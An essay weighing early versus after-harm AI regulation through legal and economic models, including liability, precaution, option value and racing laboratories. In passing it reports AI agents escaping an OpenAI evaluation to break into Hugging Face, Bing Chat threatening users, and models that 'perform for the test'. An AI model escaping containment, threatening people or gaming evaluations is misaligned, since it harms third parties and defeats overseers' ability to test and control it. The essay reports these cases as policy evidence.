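# Regulating AI before or after harm: the timing debate and the cost objection to precaution

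## When to regulate and what is meant by cost

Governments that want to limit the risks of artificial intelligence must decide when to act. Early regulation (ex ante) means binding duties that apply before the harm they address has occurred, such as licensing, testing, audits or disclosure. After-harm regulation (ex post) means liability, enforcement or new law that follows an actual harm. The European Union's AI Act is early regulation because its rules for certain high-risk systems will bind companies from December 2027, whether or not those systems have hurt anyone. Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over a suicide, is after-harm regulation because a court decides whether the company is liable for a death that has already occurred.

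The main argument against early rules is the cost objection, the claim that they cost more than they save. Critics of governments and AI companies say that officials and executives often spoke of the dangers of advanced AI, then dropped the concern once the rules it led to carried a cost. They see a precedent in climate policy. The critics suspect solution aversion, psychologists' term for the tendency to doubt that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy.

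Fading concern does not prove the charge, because it has other possible explanations. People may have learned that the risk was smaller than they had feared, or the concern may have been a business strategy all along. Kayser-Bril (2026) takes the second view in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that tracks automated decision-making. Tobacco executives in 1953 answered unwelcome findings by asking for more research, whereas AI executives, he argues, talked up future catastrophe to make documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. Some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and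 Anthropic had signed. She then praised American voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril infers motive from this sequence, though he grants that a secret plan is unlikely. Von der Leyen's change of position would fit the charge about cost equally well.

A government may also reverse a policy because power has changed hands, even if the people who wrote it have not changed their minds. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI safety reporting as one of his first acts. Foreign pressure can have a similar effect. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), political commentators saw the Trump Administration's influence in the European Commission's decision to revise the AI Act.

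Each explanation implies different evidence. If cost drove the change, the same people should play down the danger soon after a forecast of expense, without new evidence about the danger. If they changed their minds because they learned more, such evidence should have come first. If power changed hands, different people should be in office, but individual opinions should stay the same. If the alarm was a strategy from the start, those who raised it should never have backed a binding rule that hurt them.

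### When liability is enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of when a society can rely on regulation after harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue that party, and what each system costs to administer.

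A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this into mathematics. A firm spends an amount x on care. An accident that does harm h then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)h.

A firm that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y},

where q is the probability that someone sues after an accident and y is the firm's assets. If a suit is certain and the assets cover the harm, the two expressions are the same, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. If a suit is uncertain or the assets fall short, the firm takes too little. The regulator has a different weakness. It cannot observe how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard that suits the average firm, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more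 dangerous ones.

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm that firms could cause is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. If regulation is used alone, the best uniform standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

| Firm's assets and chance of a suit | Better method if only one applies | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76.00 |
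| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When regulation and liability both apply, the threat of a suit leads riskier firms to take more care than the rule requires, so the required minimum can be lower than under regulation alone. If firms have assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, liability adds nothing to regulation because the threat is too weak to change any firm's behaviour.

A catastrophic AI accident looks more like that last case. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets trains a model that could do $2 trillion of damage, and the chance of being sued after an accident is one in two. When the company decides how much to spend on safety, it will count an accident as a $50 billion loss, one fortieth of the damage. It would count an accident ten times as bad as the same loss, because it cannot lose more than its assets. A party that cannot pay all it legally owes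 is called judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this problem with a model of accidents.

Diffuse harm weakens liability in another way. If criminals use a model to take small sums from millions of people, no single victim has much reason to go to court. Tracing the cause may also be impossible, for instance when someone copies a freely downloadable model, modifies it and uses it in an attack. Shavell's example of an untraceable harm was a lung cancer that might have come from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. But liability can cope with serious AI incidents that have an identifiable victim and a known source. In July 2026, for example, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

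Knowledge about the risk, by contrast, favours liability, because developers understand their own models better than an agency does. That gap may be growing. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told a panel in September 2026 that only people with access to large amounts of computing power can do the research needed to hold the laboratories accountable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). An agency that knows less than the developers could easily set a bad standard. But in Shavell's extended model, regulation does better than liability if all firms underestimate a common danger by a large enough margin and the regulator sees it more clearly. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI developers are making that mistake.

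Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is a prominent sceptic of early AI rules. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he conceded that one can reasonably believe liability, insurance and markets will not deal efficiently with a very unlikely catastrophe. He thinks governments are best placed to handle such risks.

Liability also has some of the costs that people attribute to regulation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make errors, so firms cannot predict what they will owe, and this uncertainty discourages entry and innovation. A safety standard that a firm can meet in advance, in return for lower or no liability, may then lead to more activity. Liability can also be slow. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School told the Broadband Breakfast panel that the United States had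 gone three decades without a legal framework for social media. The country relied on tort suits instead, which most recently led to Meta's $17 billion settlement with state attorneys general.

### Precaution and the Collingridge dilemma

The precautionary principle is the usual argument for acting before the evidence is complete. Governments adopted its best-known form in 1992 as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible.

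Lawyers and philosophers class this as a weak version. It rules out one excuse for delay but does not oblige anyone to act, and because it requires measures to be cost-effective, they can still be opposed on grounds of cost. Strong versions shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to introduce a technology, who must first show that it is safe. The weak version would be enough to justify a duty to publish test results, but a strong one would be needed to justify an AI agency modelled on drug approval, which would bar release until the developer had satisfied the regulator.

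In an interview published by the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell describes precaution as releasing a product with guardrails that keep any harm small. She objects that designing guardrails requires knowing what the harm might be. With a new medicine, the people at risk are those who take it, and earlier testing gives some idea of a safe dose. A regulator of general-purpose AI has much less of this information.

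Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments already act on risks they cannot quantify, in areas such as pandemics and genetic modification. When a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, he recommends a maximin strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin does not account for how likely each worst outcome is, so the policy it favors depends heavily on which disasters one includes. Vice President Vance has warned that an American pause could leave the country subject to AI under Chinese control. Anyone who considers that worse than an AI accident can use the same rule to argue for moving quickly. Tokson also accepts that a particular regulation may be unjustified if the benefits it blocks outweigh the harms.

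The difficulty behind the timing debate is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply but does not yet know which changes it needs. By the time the harms are plain, firms have invested, habits have formed and change has become expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. A related idea in economics is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse decision until more is known.

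*The red flag (not that one)* (John Q, 2026) presents the history of the motor car in Britain as an example of learning late. Britain scrapped its speed limits for cars in 1931, after drivers had largely ignored them for years. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists, though barely a tenth of households owned a car. Britain introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas in 1935. The police enforced it, and road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year, although compulsory driving tests began the same year, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to the limit. Britain corrected its mistake after many deaths because road deaths happen a few at a time and anyone can count them. Many AI harms may be like that, but a catastrophe would not provide a series of smaller losses to learn from.

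### Four claims about cost

People who say early rules cost too much can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

The narrowest cost objection concerns compliance, meaning what a firm spends on lawyers, auditors, testing staff and paperwork to meet a rule. Researchers can estimate this cost before a rule takes effect and measure it afterwards from accounts and surveys. How much it matters depends on who pays it. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, describes the tiers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits. Very large developers would also have to retain licensed organisations to assess them continuously. That top tier begins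 at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. An ordinary audit fee would matter little to a firm with that budget, but it might put a start-up out of business.

The claim about delayed benefits concerns products that arrive late or never, and the sums could be far larger. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, argues that a rule can reduce the harm it targets and still leave society worse off if it slows innovation enough. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further, arguing that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. On a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, the economist John Cochrane cited Europe's rejection of genetically modified food and the long halt in nuclear power. He blames the nuclear halt for expensive electricity and for the climate problem.

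This is the hardest of the claims to test. Nobody can observe the medicine that an unregulated laboratory would have found, so the evidence has to come from comparisons, such as of product launches before and after a rule, or in places with and without it. Historical examples are weaker evidence because those who make the argument tend to choose technologies they believe turned out well and leave out harmful ones such as asbestos.

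Early rules may also favour large incumbents, since a fixed cost is a smaller burden for a big firm. The relevant evidence is on market shares, new entrants and investment in small companies. The amuse on X piece focuses less on audit fees than on the supply of auditors. If very few organisations hold a licence to assess models, a young company could run out of money while it waits. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to examine that market every year. Cochrane argues more broadly that vague fears often serve as a public excuse for businesses that want protection from competition. This claim is hard to reconcile with the assumption that big companies resist rules because rules hurt them. OpenAI should want a rule that entrenches it, and its lobbyists are reportedly backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

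Cost can also refer to losing ground to foreign rivals, which for American politicians means China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has said that the way to win is to out-innovate China without European-style regulation, and Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Lobbyists used the same argument for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Testing it requires knowing whether investment, researchers and the technical lead shift to other countries when one country regulates, and whether the rival regulates too. It also matters whom a rule binds. European rules apply to anyone who sells in Europe, including American and Chinese sellers. Anthropic has adopted the EU's watermarking standard for all its users, according to Broadband Breakfast. Frazier puts Europe's share of global open-source model use near 2 per cent, but he also notes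 that capital, computing power and talent are concentrated in two countries, so the figure doesn't show how much of the effect comes from European law and how much from having less of all three.

### The dispute over evidence

A government has to decide how much proof of danger it needs before it accepts any of these costs. Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" multiplied in 2024, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell collected and answered them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

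Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that no one can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. They conclude that governments should not act on such estimates. Tokson answers that one can break the scenario into parts that do have precedents, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. His precedents are machines that outperform people, systems that pursue the wrong goal, and species that a more capable species has wiped out. But each estimate rests on a loose analogy, and multiplying them compounds the error. Tokson's stronger point is that policymakers need not wait for precise odds.

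Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to rely on existing law until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies and for research to supply that evidence.

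Ball favours restraint for a different reason, which does not depend on the risk being small. He puts the chance of general superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 per cent, but he told Wiblin that he fears early rules will lock in mistakes. A legislature might target rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power, or tie duties to the computing power used in training when it should regulate companies. It might also cripple the freely available models that could keep a few firms from dominating. A writer on AI companions in Lawfare makes a similar case and proposes that legislators limit how long such laws last, which is in line with Collingridge's thinking. Ball himself moved towards regulation as he learned more. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him.

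In October 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen gave a further reason to hold off. He believes much of the American economy ends up overregulated once rules arrive, so AI can stay lightly regulated for now, and overregulation will have decades or centuries to catch up. According to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), he offered no data for this and did not define how much oversight would be too much. Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?* reports that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment also expects rules but argues against waiting, because he thinks delay leaves a frightened public to draft them and produces worse law.

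*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that when Congress passes no statute, officials improvise with laws meant for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. A company might well find improvised restrictions like this harder to plan around than a statute.

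Casper and colleagues criticize the demand for proof itself. They argue that the available evidence is biased towards what is easy to measure, has happened before, and suits the companies that hold the data. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions, which encouraged engineers to neglect warnings, and was destroyed on its tenth. Companies that would face regulation also employ or fund much of the research community. Five of the seventeen people who signed the Bommasani article had industry affiliations that it did not disclose.

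They therefore distinguish substantive rules, which restrict what a firm may make or sell, from process rules, which require it to document and disclose what it does. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because without one the evidence may never emerge.

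They also set recent statements on AI beside near-identical ones from opponents of tobacco and climate policy. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because by 1965 a large body of research had tied smoking to lung cancer, and nothing comparable exists for an AI catastrophe. The same call for more evidence could therefore be an evasion when made about tobacco but a fair description of what is known about AI. The argument for process rules still holds without the comparison, and it appeals to some on the other side, since Ball too is willing to take small steps now. But process rules impose burdens, and their advocates still have to show that the information gained justifies them.

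Economists had a version of this debate in July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers, sixteen of them Nobel laureates, signed a statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). According to the text reproduced in Fortune (2026), the signatories hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the change and to build "incentives, guardrails" and institutions. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The statement does not commit its signatories to any particular rule, which helps explain why people with views as different as Paul Krugman's and Tyler Cowen's could sign it, and why Cowen's post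 in October does not contradict it.

Cochrane objected on the Cato Institute podcast that the signatories had skipped the first step in the economics of regulation. He argued that anyone who wants a rule should document a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might also fail. With unemployment at 4.1 per cent, he saw no sign of mass job losses, and he thought governments could react to problems as they occurred, as they had with aviation safety. This is reasonable for employment, since job losses show up in monthly statistics and a government can respond to them. It is less convincing for the dangers that Cochrane himself ranks higher, which he calls "unknown unknowns". Regulators learned from early air crashes that each killed a limited number of people, and the harm from an unknown danger may not be so limited.

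In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas call for a standardised, independently verified system to track the harms that AI does. Such a record would help most with recurring harms, such as fraud or discrimination, where regulators could use it to judge whether a rule was worth its cost. For a disaster that has not happened yet, regulators would have to rely on near misses and on tests of the models. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) warns that models "perform for the test" and that the benchmarks on which AI oversight rests fail to capture this.

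## Economic models of acting early and of waiting

A government that decides later can decide with better information. People usually cite this option value of waiting as an argument against early rules, but it favours waiting only if acting is the step that cannot be undone. Rules can be hard to undo because agencies, auditors and established firms come to depend on them and resist repeal. Harms can also be hard to undo, since nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. A government that waits for proof may therefore lose the chance to prevent the damage.

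### A two-year example

In this invented example, a new product has probability p of doing harm worth 200 a year. A rule costing 10 a year would prevent all of the harm. By the end of the first year, everyone knows whether the harm is real.

If the government acts at once, it pays 10 in the first year. In the second year, it keeps the rule and pays another 10 if the harm is real, or repeals the rule if not, so the expected cost is 10 + 10p. If the government waits, it bears an expected harm of 200p in the first year and adopts the rule in the second year only if the harm is real, which adds 10p and brings the expected cost to 210p. Acting at once is cheaper when 10 + 10p is less than 210p, which is when p is above 5%.

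Now suppose that half of the first-year harm persists into the second year, whatever the government does that year. This adds 100p to the cost of waiting, so the threshold falls to 10/300, or 3.3%.

The threshold moves the other way if the government cannot repeal the rule. Acting then costs a certain 20 and waiting costs 210p, so acting is cheaper only when p is above 20/210, or 9.5%. The result is the same if the rule stops the learning, as a ban might. The government would enter the second year knowing no more than before, and at any p above 5% it would do better to keep paying for the rule than to repeal it.

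| | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government can repeal the rule | 10 + 10p | 210p | 5% |
| Same, but half the first-year harm persists | 10 + 10p | 310p | 3.3% |
| The rule is permanent or stops the learning | 20 | 210p | 9.5% |
| Same, but half the first-year harm persists | 20 | 310p | 6.5% |

The third row shows the option value. When p is 5%, a permanent rule costs 20, and so does never regulating, since the expected harm over two years is 5% of 400. Waiting a year and then deciding costs only 10.5, so the option to wait is worth 9.5. Making the rule expire after a year would remove most of this advantage, which supports Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions.

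The example assumes that a government can adopt a rule as soon as it learns the truth. If passing the rule took the first half of the second year, waiting would add 100p in harm and the threshold would fall to about 3.4%, almost as low as with lasting damage. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues for building the capacity to govern now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. In the example, a government that can respond quickly loses less by waiting.

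In this example, the threshold depends less on irreversibility than on the size of the harm. Irreversibility moves the threshold between 3.3% and 9.5%, a factor of about three. If the harm were 20 a year instead of 200, the threshold in the first row would rise from 5% to 50%. People who agree about option value can therefore still disagree about a rule because they expect different harms or costs.

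### Learning from time and learning from use

In the best-known model of gradual adoption, from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors cannot switch back.

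Take the case in which the new technology suits every sector equally well. A planner acting for society should let a sector switch only when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is the immediate gain in output, where Q_N and Q_O are the outputs of the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket contains what a stuck sector loses permanently: the old technology's output, and the amount by which the damage (δ times the new technology's output) exceeds what the new technology still produces. The discount rate is ρ, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

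Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability would fall to about 8%. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow at an increasing pace.

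The most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if growth is very fast, the loss from a short delay is small compared with the value of the distant future. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when it grows at 2.6% and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8%. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, because the planner would keep the technology there in the long run even after a disaster.

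These durations depend heavily on the example's assumption that the two technologies have equal quality in the first year, so switching brings no gain at first. Under the condition above, with the paper's numbers for the slower case, no sector switches until about year 18. If the new technology started 20% better, the first sectors would switch in about year 3, though full adoption would still take about 35 years.

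The case for delay depends on irreversibility and on the assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. The paper measures neither. It assumes that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and it gets the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. As an example of irreversibility, it gives language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Acemoglu and Lensman call the uncertainty about the key values huge.

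The model supports regulation as well as slow adoption, because firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too soon. Each firm counts only the damage that it would suffer itself. A tax on use could correct this if the government set it separately for each sector. A single rate for all sectors would slow adoption but could not change which sectors adopt first, which matters because the most dangerous uses may also be the most profitable. The government can improve on no regulation by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The paper compares this with the EU's stricter duties on high-risk uses.

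Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover a harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, wider use makes discovery more likely, so caution also delays it.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 if it is harmful, which has probability μ. Someone who looked only at the first period would adopt it if μ were below 25%. But if adoption is reversible, full use in the first period reveals the truth, and the planner can withdraw the technology if it is harmful. Ignoring discounting, the expected value is 1 − 4μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second. The sum is positive up to a μ of 40%, so even a mild pessimist should adopt at once. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft would give 67%, because of a sign error.)

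Using AI in a fraction x of the economy gives a chance x of discovering the harm. If adoption is irreversible, the discovery helps only the remaining 1 − x, so its value is proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest when half the economy has adopted. An optimistic planner, who expects benefits to exceed damage, therefore keeps AI out of part of the economy, while a moderately pessimistic planner who would otherwise have stayed out may try it in a small part. Gans compares these results with those for what he calls lab learning, the kind that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table gives the effect on early adoption, compared with a planner who cannot learn at all.

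| How people learn about the harm | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory, or simply with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans points out that governments already test drugs and building materials before use, but that laboratory tests can miss what happens when millions of people change their behaviour, as with a new social media algorithm. AI in schools might discourage students at first and later give them better ways to learn. For such harms, a limited release may reveal more than a long delay. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe, since learning from use works only if the first signs of harm are survivable. Tests do reveal some dangers, but the testing itself can cause harm, as when OpenAI's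 agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face.

Gans does not measure how quickly either method reveals harm, and he says the two are hard to rank in theory. Better laboratory tests would reduce the need to learn about harm from public use. Investment in limiting damage afterwards, such as in cybersecurity, would also make early learning less urgent.

Gans compares legal instruments in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, a working paper first issued in July 2024. When firms can choose between two technological paths of uncertain danger, he finds that liability does better than early restrictions in many scenarios, depending on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefit. Shavell's work suggests that this could fail when a firm could not pay for the harm, because liability is then much less effective. Liability, which applies after harm, can also discourage innovation.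 In his paper on learning, Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants, a different industry, fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

### How much risk growth is worth

Acemoglu and Lensman count damage in the same units as output, so a large enough gain can always offset it, which is a doubtful way to treat human extinction. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, if the same technology could raise incomes and kill everyone. He said in SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* that AI could matter more than electricity or the internet and also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

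He presents two models, according to Markus' Academy (2023), a lecture series at Princeton. In both, a planner decides whether society should use AI. The simpler one fits in a line. Society uses AI for T years, during which consumption grows at a rate g and the risk of extinction is m a year, and then stops. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−mT) × u(c),

where the first term is the probability of surviving and u(c) is the well-being that people get from the consumption c they have reached by then. The best moment to stop is when

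u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / m.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive relatively more, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the risk.

How soon that point comes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. Suppose g is 10%, m is 1%, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. The planner stops using AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner uses AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times as rich, and the chance of extinction over that period is 33%. With somewhat stronger curvature, where doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the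 planner stops after four and a half years. People are then 57% richer, and the chance of extinction over that period is about 4%.

The gap is so large because logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough extra wealth can compensate for almost any risk. In the second case, well-being starts at 6 and no amount of consumption can lift it above 7, so even infinite wealth would not be worth a single gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

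The ceiling applies only to consumption. If AI also led to medicines that lengthened lives, both the benefit and the risk would be measured in lives, and a planner could reasonably accept more risk. In this framework, Andreessen's claim that slowing AI would lead to deaths is a stronger argument than any forecast of national income, but it still requires an estimate of how many lives AI would save and how soon.

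Economists have tried to infer the curvature of utility from how people save, invest and insure themselves, and their estimates differ widely. Those choices involve ordinary gains and losses, so they provide little evidence of how people would value being 55 times richer. Nobody has measured the annual risk of extinction either. The climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus had a comparable dispute, in which the conclusions depended largely on the discount rate, as they depend on curvature here.

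Society has options besides using AI and stopping for good. Jones later wrote a paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk, which he lists in his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, adds the option of a pause. In August 2025 its author announced that the code behind the results on pauses had contained an error, and that after the correction a pause was worthwhile in some cases where it had not been before. Even a model this simple can lead to the wrong policy if the program misses the best option.

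### Labs in a race

Jones's model has a single planner, but real AI companies decide separately, and each has to consider what its rivals will do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three laboratories working toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Reaching that goal early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

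A laboratory compares the risk that another month of delay would remove with what the month would cost it. With N laboratories, it slows down only if the reduction in risk, added up across the industry, is greater than

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each laboratory bears only its own share of the risk it creates for everyone. The second term reflects competition for the prize. With Gan's numbers, the total is 8.3% a month. A rule that set one pace for all three laboratories would slow them whenever a month's delay cut the risk by more than r (0.25%), because a delay that applies to everyone gives no rival an advantage.

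| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it adopts the slowest pace in the table, its rivals reduce their share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed. If every laboratory spent 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Part of the gain disappears because the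 laboratories respond to the lower danger by racing faster.

More competition also raises the chance of catastrophe in the model, from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four or five. Fewer entrants therefore make everyone safer in this model, whereas those who object that early rules favour incumbents treat the loss of new entrants as a harm. Publishing every research finding immediately would have a similar effect to a common rule, because no laboratory could get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

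These percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, and chooses κ to produce that result. This calculation gives the strength that the incentive to race would need to have, but is not evidence that the incentive is that strong. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

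The case for delay depends most on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates month by month. Without that assumption, a slower transition would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories. Gan sets the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures scenario. Nobody has measured how much safer an extra month of research makes AI.

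The common rule also maximises only the value of the three companies, so it is not the best policy for society as a whole. It leaves out the benefits to consumers and the losses a catastrophe would inflict on everyone else. The model therefore does not estimate what the public loses when powerful AI arrives more than four years later, which someone arguing from delayed benefits would want to know. Other models of racing reach different conclusions. Gan describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, also from 2026, in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high.

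### Weak rules on downstream firms

Binding rules can also fail if they apply to the wrong company. Most AI products pass through at least two companies, one that trains a general model and one that adapts it for a purpose such as taking clinical notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, shows how a lenient rule on the second company could make the product less safe. Many people would prefer to regulate that company because its product is the one that reaches the public.

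In this model, the developer of a general-purpose AI model first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. A downstream company then adds its own investment, and the two share the revenue. A rule sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. If only the downstream company must meet the minimum, the developer can cut its own safety investment, knowing that the downstream company will have to make up the difference.

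An early version of the paper contains a simpler game in which the companies choose only how much safety to add. In an example with invented numbers, each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each company spends the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no rule, each adds half a unit.

| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
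|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Finished product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6, finished product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the law requires less safety than the market was already providing. The developer stops investing, the downstream company does just enough to comply, and the product gets worse. The developer profits from the rule, while the downstream company loses nearly everything. In the third row, the law requires more from both companies. Each wanted the other to invest more but could not count on it until the rule required it. Safety and both companies' profits rise, contrary to the usual assumption that a safety rule must reduce the profits of the firms it binds.

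Laufer and colleagues prove that rules can backfire in this way whenever costs rise with the square of investment, the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation, and the interference between the two stays within certain limits. For this to happen, the minimum must be at or below the level the market would have reached anyway. A rule on the developer alone does not backfire.

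Cost is a common reason to weaken a bill or to move its duties from developers to the companies that use their models. In this model, a legislature that does both could do worse than if it had passed nothing, even if it means the bill as a cautious first step.

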